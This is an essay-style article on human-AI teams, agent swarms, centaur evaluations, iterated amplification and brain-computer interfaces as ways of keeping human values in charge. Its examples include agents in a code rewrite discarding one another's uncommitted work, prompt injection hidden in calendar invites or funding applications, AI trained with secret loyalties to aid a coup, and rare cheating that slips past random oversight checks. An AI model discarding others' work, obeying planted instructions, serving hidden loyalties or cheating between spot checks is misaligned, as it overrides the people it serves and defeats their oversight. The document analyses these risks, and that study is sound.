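# Human-AI Teams, Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Preservation of Human Values

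## What the arrangements are and how human values could be lost in them

Human-AI teaming covers arrangements in which people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems share the work of deciding and acting. Proposals for it date back to about 1960, and current versions range from one person consulting a chatbot to one person directing dozens of programs at once. Some researchers would rather change the person than the division of work, either by connecting the brain to a computer or by raising human intelligence. Advocates of all these arrangements hope, among other things, to keep people involved in deciding and acting as AI grows more capable. Critics doubt that people will stay involved for long, or fear that those who do will come to want different things.

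In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, had AI agents rewrite it in another programming language. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, without instruction at each step. Bun ran to 535,496 lines, and Sumner reckoned that a small team would have needed a year. As Sumner recounted in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows running on Claude, the AI model of the company Anthropic. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a disinterested witness.)

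Sumner left nearly all the writing to the agents. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old language should map onto the new one, then had Claude turn the discussion into a guide. He read the guide and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new version and two others looked for faults in it. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another. One set its uncommitted changes aside, another brought such changes back, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands, and later split the work across four copies of the code with 16 agents on each. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute. For most of the 11 days he read outputs, and when he found a fault he changed the process instead of correcting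 the code by hand.

For the new Bun to reflect what Sumner values, four conditions had to hold. First, he had to put his aims into a form that agents could work from. He wanted fewer crashes, unchanged behaviour and code his team could still maintain, but a test suite with a million checks covers behaviour well and maintainability hardly at all. Second, the agents had to pursue those aims rather than a related goal, such as passing the tests by any means. Third, his reading and his power to stop the run had to affect the result. Fourth, his wishes had to remain his own throughout. Sumner did change his mind, since he began by expecting the attempt to fail and a few days later had decided to adopt the result. Other cases are harder to judge, but this change looks harmless because a test suite that predated the rewrite prompted it, and it altered his beliefs about the tool rather than his idea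 of good software.

### Four arrangements and two questions

Sumner was directing an agent swarm, a group of AI agents that work in parallel under one person's or organisation's direction and often pass work to one another. A centaur is a closer pairing in which a person and an AI system work on one task together and the person makes the final decisions. The word comes from chess, where human players teamed up with programs. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. An enhanced human is a person who has become more intelligent through a deliberate biological change, such as a drug or genetic selection, and who need not work with AI at all.

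It helps to ask of each arrangement who sets the goal and who can stop the action.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who can stop the action |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | The person, often with the AI system's suggestions in view | The person, at each decision |
| Directed agent swarm | The person sets the main goal; agents set many of the smaller ones | The person, on noticing a problem in time |
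| Brain-computer interface | The person, though a device that writes to the brain might affect the wish itself | The person, or whoever controls the device |
| Enhanced human | The person | The person, and other people through law and custom |

The arrangements can combine. A person could direct a swarm through a BCI, because a BCI is a channel rather than a way of dividing work. An enhanced person could also direct a swarm.

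Stopping the action can also mean two different things. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before the system acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Sumner was on the loop for most of the 6,502 commits (recorded changes to the code) that the project produced in 11 days, and in the loop at the end, when he decided whether to adopt the result as a whole. Machine-learning researchers also say "human in the loop" when a person's feedback is used to improve a model, whether or not that person can approve or refuse its actions. Tong (2026) uses the phrase in this sense in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration.

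### Where the idea came from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped for a partnership between people and computers as close as the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. Licklider had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He admitted that one subject was a poor sample. Still, he took the log as a reason to divide the labour, with machines doing the preparatory work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

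Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that were meant to be fully automatic but fell short. Their operators did whatever the designers had failed to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". This is an early description of people who take part in a system without directing it.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that in the distant future machines alone would dominate thinking. A study group on the US Air Force's future needs had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history, but he did not say who would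 set the goals after them.

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a programme for what he called augmentation. The word now means using technology to extend what a person can do, as opposed to automation, which does the work without the person. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect at a large screen, designing a house on a hillside with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect places the walls and windows, and the clerk redraws the view, looks up specifications, and computes that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology". By language he meant the concepts with which a person divides up the world, so his programme aimed from the start to change how its users think.

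Tong treats Licklider and Engelbart as founders of rival traditions, with Licklider's computer as a teammate and Engelbart's as a tool. The contrast is useful but a little too simple. Licklider gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition, and Engelbart's tool affects its user more deeply than most teammates do.

### Whose values, and three ways to lose them

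Values here are what guides people's decisions, individually and collectively. "Human values" may mean one person's, a group's or humanity's. These can conflict, so an agent that perfectly served one party's values might serve another's badly. For example, Sumner wanted to stop worrying about crashes, his colleagues needed code they could maintain, Bun's users needed their programs to keep working, and Anthropic had an interest in showing what its model could do.

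An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want or value. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that when papers defined alignment at all, their definitions varied and were often shallow. They proposed treating alignment as a continuing process between people and agents that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Their search covered computer-science papers up to November 2023, before swarms like Sumner's, but their observation that agents may shape human values as well as carry them out applies even more now. If so, an AI system could be perfectly aligned with a person whose values it had helped to change.

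Value drift is a gradual change in what a person, group or AI system values that nobody decided to make. Drift is not bad by definition. Alien preferences are preferences of an AI system, or of a human-AI combination, that the people concerned did not choose and would not endorse if they understood them. For example, if training had left some AI agents favouring code that passes tests over code that a person can follow, a company that ships whatever passes would act on the same preference, though nobody there had chosen it.

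People can lose their values in these arrangements in three ways. The most obvious is loss of control, where the AI does something the person did not want. For example, Sumner's agents interfered with one another's uncommitted work, which he noticed within minutes and could fix.

Loss of influence is harder to notice. People's decisions stop affecting outcomes, either because someone has removed people from the process or because their approval has become a formality. The Bun rewrite added more than a million lines of code, which would take eleven and a half days to read at a line a second without sleep. Sumner relied instead on tests and on agents that reviewed the code, but he could still have refused the result. If a manager received a change of that size every morning and had never rejected one, the outcome would be the same without her signature, even though it was still required. Writers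 on AI risk use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the same loss happening slowly across an economy, a culture and a state as AI replaces the human work on which they depended.

Lastly, the person's own values may change even though she still makes the decisions. For example, a novelist who drafts with an AI system for some years may come to prefer the tidy plots it proposes to the strange ones she used to write, though she made every choice along the way. This change is the hardest for the person herself to detect because she judges the results by her changed values, whereas a person who has lost control at least gets a result she dislikes.

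Remedies for one of these losses can worsen another. A closer link between person and machine is an obvious remedy for loss of control, but it may also give the machine more influence over the person. Tong argues that good teams depend on the AI explaining itself and the person correcting it, so that each adapts to the other, but accepts that the AI's outputs may come to influence human decisions and social norms. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists similar effects among the dangers of generative AI: people lose skills that they hand over, and the framing of an answer can steer their choices. Both works are surveys, so they give reason to think that the same link provides both control and influence on the person, but they don't show how large either effect is. A BCI would be the extreme case. A device that read intentions quickly and accurately might give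 very fine control, but if it also wrote to the brain, it could directly change the wishes it was supposed to serve.

Requiring a person to approve every step is not a simple solution either. It appears to increase control, but at several hundred steps an hour it encourages people to approve steps without checking them. People who keep their distance from AI may protect their values but be poor at directing it.

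### The main views, and the state of AI in late 2026

Some researchers, including Xu, think AI should extend what people do while people keep the leading role and final authority. Advocates of brain-computer interfaces think speech and typing are too slow for people to keep up with AI. Others want to make people more intelligent before anyone builds AI that is smarter than people. Sceptics expect competition to push people out of the loop whatever the design, because waiting for a person is slow and expensive. Some philosophers deny that changed values are lost values. They argue that education and friendship change what people want, often for the better, and that working with AI might do the same.

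This dispute would matter less if agents could do little without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still described people as central to the research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the best-known benchmarks suggest.

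METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control of the process. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

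Licklider's division of labour, in which machines prepare and people judge, seems to hold up best where nobody can check an answer automatically. On 20 November, METR published further capability tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tasks required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

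## The case for people directing AI tools and agents

Licklider wanted people to set the goals and judge the results while machines did the work in between. Many people who hope to keep human values in charge of AI now defend a version of the same division of labour. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People supply the goals.
2. AI supplies speed and skill.
3. People can inspect what the AI does and correct it.
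4. So people with AI can do more than people alone, and what they do still reflects human values.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If an AI system supplied some of the goals, the results would partly reflect the system's goals. If it added no speed or skill, people would have no reason to use it. If nobody could inspect its work, people might learn too late that it had misread their goals. Most advocates concentrate on one premise and largely assume the other two.

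### Keeping the goals human

In *Cyborgism*, NicholasKees and janus (2023) defend the premise that people supply the goals. They wrote for alignment researchers who wanted help from AI but feared hastening the arrival of AI that pursues its own goals. Their proposal relies on base models, language models that developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. A base model plausibly continues a document from its opening. If the document starts with a wrong answer, the model may well add more, since documents that start with mistakes often contain more of them. They call such a model a simulator because it can continue a text in almost anyone's manner without steering it towards an outcome of its own.

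Simulators make poor research assistants because they drift off topic, lose track of long documents and vary widely from one attempt to the next. *Cyborgism* proposes accepting these flaws and having a person supply what the model lacks. The person handles the long-range planning and keeps the work grounded in reality, while the model contributes wide knowledge and unusual ideas. The main example is Loom, a program that shows a model's continuations as a branching tree. A researcher writing about how an AI system might deceive its testers could ask for five continuations of a paragraph, drop three that repeat familiar points, follow the fourth for two pages until it goes wrong, then return to the branching point and try the fifth. The researcher is "the only one steering" because nothing else involved has preferences about where the text should go.

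On this account, agents do have something like preferences, but people can rarely see them. An agent that chooses what to look up and which approach to try first may push the work slightly in one direction each time, and over thousands of choices the effect can add up. Sumner's agents made choices of this kind throughout the Bun rewrite, so *Cyborgism* reads more like a warning against his method than a defence of it.

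NicholasKees and janus admit that the line between tool and agent is hard to maintain. In their example, an engineer can improve a missile's shape and sights, but wind and vibration limit its accuracy until she installs a computer that corrects its course, and then the missile is pursuing a target by itself. They expect the same temptation to automate research tools, since records of how people steer a model would be useful for automating the steering. They also concede that most of the evidence for their approach is anecdotal. Even a person who makes every choice still picks from options she did not write. If all five continuations assume that a deceptive AI system must have a hidden goal, the researcher may never question that assumption.

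### What people and AI add to each other

In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) focus more on the premise about speed and skill. They think AI could add a great deal to what people do, but most benchmarks score what a model produces alone. Developers improve what they measure, so they end up with models that replace people instead of helping them. Haupt and Brynjolfsson therefore propose centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together.

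The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes how such a test would work. The designers decide who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. They then treat the team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. Running the test with the person alone gives f(0, L), running it with the AI alone gives f(K, 0), and running it with both gives f(K, L).

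Suppose testers plant 100 faults in a stack of contracts and give a lawyer an hour to find them. She finds 60 alone, the model finds 75 alone, and together they find 85. The model therefore adds 25 to her score, and she adds 10 to the model's. The testers can also measure how many more faults are found with each extra minute of her time. If her second half-hour turned up only one more, her firm would be tempted to cut that time.

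The results of a centaur evaluation depend heavily on what it scores. If it counts only the planted faults a team finds, a lawyer gets no credit for noticing that a legal clause would cheat her client's tenants. Such an evaluation could make people look dispensable if its designers forgot to score what they wanted people for. Still, Haupt and Brynjolfsson seem to be right that solo benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model assists. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) ranked models both on working alone and on assisting. On five of seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best assistant. Results on whether human-AI teams outperform AI alone are more mixed.

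Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, also call for centaurs, but they mean models that have learned from human intuition, which they describe as a merger instead of a partnership. Saghafian's laboratory worked with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, on reducing transplant patients' risk of readmission. The model that incorporated experts' intuition performed best, the algorithm without it came second, and the experts came last. So people may have something to contribute even where they perform worst on their own.

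This kind of centaur gives less support to the premise that people can inspect and correct AI's work. Once a model has learned the experts' intuition, it can keep applying what they thought at the time of training without their involvement. Saghafian and Idan also report that people resist a centaur's recommendations less because these are closer to human thinking, which helps when a recommendation is good but also makes a bad one easier to accept. Saghafian and Idan accept that intuition deserves trust only where the expert has seen many similar cases and had reliable feedback. Transplant doctors get feedback when they find out which patients came back, but nobody has had much practice at deciding how far to trust a swarm.

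### Correcting more than a person can read

In his essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers the premise about correction in organisations whose members make decisions by vote. Few members have time to study every decision, but putting one AI system in charge would give everyone a single target to manipulate. The Daily Hodl (2025) reported his response to a warning that attackers could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data by hiding commands in a calendar invitation. Buterin said that if an AI system allocated funding, applicants would plant instructions to "gimme all the money" wherever they could.

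His alternative is an open market of models that a human jury checks. Suppose a foundation wants to divide $10 million among 5,000 software projects. Anyone may enter a model that proposes a division. The jury studies a small random sample of questions, such as whether one project contributed more than another, and the foundation follows the models that agree best with the jury. Entrants don't know which questions the jury will pick, so they have a reason to answer them all as the jury would. This lets a few human judgements guide the whole division. Buterin applies the same thinking to AI design in general. According to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*, he complained about the rush to make AI as agentic as possible and argued that more openings for human input would improve both results and safety.

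Random checks work better against frequent errors than against rare ones. If the jury checks one decision in 100 and a model cheats on one in 10,000, then over a million decisions the model cheats 100 times and the jury can expect to check only one of those cases. A foundation could probably tolerate missing the other 99, but an army could not if one of them started a war.

The jury also has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano worked on what to do when it can't, because the AI's answers are too difficult for any unaided person to judge. His proposal, iterated amplification, uses AI to raise the person's judgement along with the AI's ability. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out a version in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018). In outline, the procedure has four steps:

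1. Developers train a model to answer simple questions as a particular person would.
2. The person receives a harder question and several copies of the model. She splits the question into easier ones, passes these to the copies and combines their answers.
3. The developers train a new model to produce directly the answers that the person and her assistants reached together.
4. The person receives copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats with harder questions.

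Suppose a mayor wants to know whether to close an old bridge. She splits the question into ten smaller ones, such as what repairs would cost and who would have to drive further. Ten AI assistants each answer one as well as she could in ten minutes. She then spends ten minutes combining their answers, so the result is equivalent to 11 ten-minute efforts. The next model learns to give answers of that quality by itself, so the mayor and ten copies of it can produce the equivalent of 111 efforts. After six rounds, the total passes a million.

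The hope that the mayor's values survive depends on each round preserving them. The first model imitates her, so it answers as she would want. If her assistants answer as she would want and she decides how to use their answers, the group as a whole also answers as she would want. If the new model copies the group faithfully, she begins the next round with more capable assistants that still answer this way. She never has to supervise a system that is more capable than she and her assistants are together.

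No copy is perfect, though. Suppose each of the mayor's ten assistants gets 1% of its answers wrong, and a single wrong answer is enough to spoil her conclusion. The group would then be wrong nearly 10% of the time. Even if the next model copied the group exactly, each new assistant would be wrong that often, and ten of them would mislead her about 63% of the time.

To protect herself, she could put each question to three assistants and take the majority answer. If their mistakes were independent, the error rate on each question would fall from 1% to about 0.03%, and the group would be wrong only 0.3% of the time, less often than any one assistant. Errors would then shrink with each round, provided that training added few new ones. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the first model slightly discounted complaints from poorer districts, all 30 copies would do the same,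 the majority vote would confirm the bias and the next model would learn it. The mayor might notice a wrong repair cost because it conflicted with other figures, but a slightly wrong priority would be harder to notice because it might not conflict with anything.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five algorithmic problems, including finding the shortest path through a network, using a program in place of the person. The models learned to solve the problems, but the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's values. The method also assumes that people can split hard questions into manageable parts, which may not be possible when a question has to be considered as a whole. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues work on the same general problem under the name "amplified oversight", which means using AI to strengthen people's ability to oversee more capable AI.

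Even if iterated amplification worked perfectly, the mayor would have a smaller role at the end than at the start, because the final model answers without her. It may answer just as she and a million assistants would have, so she has not lost control, but she has no say over a particular answer unless someone asks her.

### What counts as augmentation

Nearly everyone in this debate favours augmentation, but they disagree about which ways of working count as augmentation. A claims assessor at an insurance company might work with AI in four ways in a single day. In the morning she handles three disputed fire claims. She reads each file, reaches a view and then asks an AI system for evidence against it. Before lunch she writes guidance on flood damage in a long exchange with the system, which rewrites her paragraphs and defends its suggestions when she objects. After lunch she has it write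 40 routine letters, which she glances at before sending. At three o'clock she starts on a queue of 200 small claims that AI agents have already decided. The software gives her 30 seconds to approve or refuse each decision and reports her speed to her manager.

The writer Cory Doctorow would call the assessor a reverse centaur from three o'clock onward. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), he uses the term for a person who assists a machine. One example is a delivery driver who works to a machine's schedule while cameras track the driver's eyes. Another is a radiologist whose hospital has dismissed most of her colleagues and kept her to approve an AI system's diagnoses at great speed and take the blame for its mistakes. The assessor's job in the late afternoon is similar, because she is formally in the loop but just signs off at the pace the software sets. The same AI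 system could have assisted her as it did in the morning, so Doctorow's complaint is mainly about how employers choose to use the technology.

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, studied how people work with AI when nobody tells them how. They gave 244 consultants the AI model GPT-4 and asked them to recommend one of a company's brands and write a memo to its chief executive. In nearly 5,000 exchanges, they found three styles of working with the model.

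| Style | Share of consultants | Who chose what to do | Who chose how to do it | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | The person | Largely the AI | Persuasive, but less accurate than the centaurs' |
| Centaur | 14% | The person | The person | Persuasive and the most accurate |
| Self-automator | 27% | The AI | The AI | Less persuasive than the others', and less accurate than the centaurs' |

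Under this scheme, the assessor is a centaur with the fire claims, a cyborg with the flood guidance and a self-automator with the letters. Cyborgs in this sense let the AI do much of the steering, unlike the ones NicholasKees and janus had in mind. Some of the consultants who worked as cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its answers and believed it when it confidently defended wrong ones. The same could easily happen with the assessor's flood guidance.

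The afternoon queue fits none of the three styles. Software chooses what she works on, and she makes the decision. Candelon and colleagues considered this combination possible in theory but never observed it. They suggest that people who give up control over what to do also tend to give up control over how to do it. A simpler explanation may be that no consultant would choose to work that way, whereas an employer can require it.

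The consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because more capable people chose that style. The researchers also concluded that cyborgs gained skill with AI, centaurs gained knowledge of the business and self-automators gained neither, but it is hard to tell from one task what happens to expertise over years. More strikingly, over a quarter of this highly trained group handed nearly the whole job to AI while they knew that someone was evaluating them.

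Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, distinguish amplification from delegation to capture changes over time. In amplification, a person and an AI system together outperform either alone, and the person's own ability stays the same or improves. In delegation, the AI does more and more of the reasoning and the person's ability declines. The paper proposes four measures. Let H be the person's score alone, A the AI system's score alone and T the score of the two together. In the paper's illustration, an engineer alone diagnoses faults with an accuracy of 0.70, the AI system alone with 0.80, and the two together with 0.92.

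| Measure | Formula | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Amplification Index | (T − the higher of H and A) ÷ the higher of H and A | 0.15 |
| Dependency Ratio | A ÷ T | 0.87 |
| Human Reliance Index | 1 − Dependency Ratio | 0.13 |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate | Change in H ÷ time between two tests without AI | Needs a second test |

The drift rate is the most useful of these. If the assessor decided 90 of 100 test claims correctly without AI in January and 84 in July, her drift rate would be minus one percentage point a month. Without this measure, her employer might not notice the decline, because the AI system could keep her daily results steady while she got worse at catching its mistakes.

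The Dependency Ratio is less informative than it looks. When the AI system alone outscores the person alone, the ratio equals 1 ÷ (1 + the Amplification Index), so it adds no information to the index. Di Santi and Florida suggest reading a ratio above 0.8 as domination by the AI, with a risk of delegation. But if the score is accuracy, T can't exceed 1, so any team whose AI system is more than 80% accurate will have a ratio above 0.8 whatever the person does. The ratio also doesn't measure who sets the goals, so Sumner would probably score as highly dependent on his agents even though he decided what they were for.

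Di Santi and Florida tested the measures on simulated workers. In their basic model, no combination of settings produced a team that did better than both the worker and the AI alone, even when workers lost no skill. This was almost bound to happen, because a simulated worker who used AI adopted its answer. When they added a term that let the worker's ability improve the joint answer, 556 of 1,215 runs showed a gain, but none of those runs used the most reliable AI they tried. Preserving the assessor's skill is therefore not enough for amplification. Her job must also let her use that skill to improve the answer, and 30 seconds per claim may be too little time for that.

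Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, would judge the whole workflow instead of one worker. Their paper came out of a workshop and proposes a test that they have yet to try. For AI to augment work, it has to meet six conditions:

- It produces a gain that remains after counting the time people spend on checking and repair.
- People have the competence, time, information and authority to override the AI.
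- Someone is clearly responsible for errors and for recovering from them.
- Workers continue to learn.
- Junior jobs and routes to promotion survive.
- The work still gives people a sense of purpose.

Organisations can check the first three when they introduce a system, but the others take years of observation. In Singapore, for example, 70.7% of firms that had adopted AI reported higher productivity. Wu and colleagues don't accept this as proof of a lasting gain, because the figures leave out much of the checking and rework.

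They would hand over more of a task when a qualified person can easily check the result, when errors are reversible and when little is at stake. The assessor's 40 letters do well by that standard because a wrong letter is easy to spot and correct, so she may be right to automate them, even though she learns nothing from automating them. But if new recruits used to learn the business by writing these letters, the company may find in ten years that nobody is competent to judge a disputed fire claim. The afternoon queue already fails the standard, because half a minute is rarely enough to understand a claim, and people whose claims the company refuses may struggle to get a mistake corrected.

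I think the workflow test is the best of these accounts for deciding how an organisation should use AI, mainly because it checks whether people could still take over.

However, none of the accounts addresses whether the goals are good. The assessor could keep her skills, authority and prospects while helping the company refuse valid claims.

### A swarm with one director

The same gap appears on a larger scale if the argument for directing AI is completely right. A swarm that faithfully carried out its director's goals would preserve the director's values, which might be very bad for everyone else.

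Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly build a workforce of AI systems that obey one person. Someone could train AI systems to appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover or develop weapons.

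Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, a project that would otherwise have needed a team. Any member of that team could have argued, delayed or resigned, but the agents did none of these things. The rewrite was harmless, but replacing people with agents in a mass surveillance project would remove a safeguard.

One reply is to distribute AI widely. If opposition parties, newspapers and town councils all had capable agents, they could check what a government's agents were doing and resist them. Buterin's open market applies the same idea to a single decision, since no one model or owner controls the result. But even with equal access to a model, someone who can afford to run a million agents has a large advantage over someone who can run ten. Spreading the most dangerous abilities would also give them to people who want to use them for terrorism.

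Another reply relies on institutions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors check for secret loyalties, and that several parties share access to and oversight of the most capable systems. A general's AI agents might then refuse an illegal order, as a conscientious officer would.

These checks change the original argument, because agents that can refuse an order do not take all their goals from the person directing them. They also follow rules someone else has written. If one company writes those rules and trains the agents, it gains some of the power the general has lost. Outsiders would then need to be able to inspect the company's training as well as the general's orders.

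## The case for joining people to AI through brain-computer interfaces

A company can write rules for an AI agent, and a general can give it orders, because the agent is separate from both. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, regards that separation as the main danger. He told the writer Tim Urban that an AI that remains "other" is more likely to turn on people, so people should make AI part of themselves. Urban presented Musk's case in a 2017 essay on Wait But Why, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*.

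Musk bases his proposal on how the brain already works. Hunger starts in the limbic system, which is older than the cortex, where most deliberate thinking happens. People still regard that hunger as their own. Musk wants to add a "tertiary layer", a personal AI system connected to the brain so closely that its ideas would also feel like the person's own. He thinks the obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry per second. People take in a great deal through their eyes, but they send information to a computer by moving two thumbs over a phone. Musk thinks that if people communicate with AI that slowly, it will simply act independently of them.

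Musk also hopes that billions of people will have such a layer, so that no tyrant or single AI system could dominate the rest. This would partly address the worry of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar about small groups that control the best AI. However, the protection depends mainly on wide access to capable AI. Billions of people using it on their phones would provide much of the same balance, while implants in only a few people would provide none. When Urban objected that computers would still think far faster than anyone with an implant, Musk agreed that bandwidth would not solve every problem but called the approach "directionally correct".

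In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that people and AI will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant species and only one can be. He therefore thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", and he counted both electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot as possible forms of it. He also thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do, and social media feeds and search engines determine how they feel and what they think. His recommendation is odd because, in his own example of an early merge, people lose influence and come to want other things. Altman himself described getting addicted to the internet and finding the algorithms very hard to resist.

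In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin reached a similar conclusion by rejecting the alternatives. He doubted that people would trust any single body to control superintelligent AI, and most respondents to his online polls preferred a ten-year delay in AI to a monopoly over it. He also doubted that many competing AI systems would stay in balance, since the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. Even if the balance held, people could end up as the AIs' pets. He therefore wanted people to become part of the fast AI system. A BCI could cut the time people and machines take to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds, and with human feedback at every step, people would be less tempted to leave high-level planning to AI. Buterin accepted that devices that read from and write to minds are dangerous, so he wanted a security-focused open-source movement to develop them, rather than companies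 with proprietary designs.

For now, companies are doing most of the work of building these interfaces. Altman co-founded one of them, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximise human ability, agency and experience. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Merge Labs grew out of a project at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that images the brain with ultrasound, and hopes to avoid placing implants in brain tissue. Its stated aims are much milder than Altman's essay, mentioning natural interaction with AI but not rival species.

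### Five things that merging could mean

Urban admitted that he grasped the idea of being an AI one night but had lost it by the next day. Other readers had the same trouble. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for a clear explanation of how merging would make AI safe, found none, and worked through what "merging" might mean. In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021), Robert Long distinguished merging from enhancing human intelligence and from using brain data to improve alignment techniques.

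The two pieces yield five proposals. Suppose an engineer runs a city's electricity grid with an AI system, and a storm leaves not enough power to supply every district.

| Proposal | What happens on the grid | Loss it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Faster interaction | The engineer gives the same orders as before, but by thought instead of by keyboard | Loss of influence, if she was too slow to affect the result |
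| Brain signals as reward or approval | The system proposes plans and learns from her brain's reactions | Loss of control |
| Human thought in place of part of the AI | She makes the long-term plans and the system does the switching | Loss of influence, and loss of control over the plans |
| Human override | A signal from her brain replaces the system's chosen action | Loss of control |
| Brain data for alignment | Developers train the system beforehand on recordings of people's brains | Loss of control |

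Brain signals could convey more than a yes or a no. The engineer might approve a plan while feeling uneasy that it cuts off a nursing home, and a button would record only the approval. But developers would first have to learn which signals indicate unease by matching recordings to what people say they feel. Long leaves open whether this would work better than asking her for a score from one to ten. Rewarding the reaction also carries a risk, because a system trained to produce calm approval might learn to describe its plans in ways that keep her from thinking of the nursing home.

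A more ambitious idea is to replace part of the AI with human thought. niplav suggests finding the parts of a system that are most likely to go wrong, such as the long-term planner, and having people with BCIs do that work instead. Of the five proposals, this comes closest to Buterin's hope that people would keep doing the high-level planning. But it requires an AI system whose planning can be cleanly separated from its execution, and the people would have to plan fast enough for the rest of the system.

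Training AI on brain data is the most modest proposal and perhaps the most practical. Long assumes that it would need devices that only read the brain, and existing sensors worn outside the skull might be enough. A model trained on people's brain activity as well as their sentences might learn to think about the sentences as people do, instead of relying on concepts foreign to them. Brain data might also improve iterated amplification, in which AI assistants imitate a person such as the mayor with the old bridge. If the first assistants copied some of what happened in her brain while she answered, they might stay closer to her judgement on questions she had never considered. However, this proposal would not strictly merge people with AI, because the volunteers could remove their sensors afterwards.

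None of the five protects people from a change in their own values. Each uses the engineer's orders, reactions or plans as the standard the system should meet, so if she gradually stopped caring about the nursing home, a BCI that worked perfectly would pass her indifference on to the system.

### How an implant reads an intention

Noland Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down for about eight years when he received the first Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for LIFE magazine, describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The electrodes lie close enough to individual neurons to pick up their electrical pulses.

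To calibrate such a device, a participant tries to move his hand in known directions while software records how often each neuron fires. Some neurons fire faster when he tries to move right and others when he tries to move left. The simplest decoders then calculate the cursor's speed as a weighted sum:

speed to the right = w₁(r₁ − b₁) + w₂(r₂ − b₂) + …

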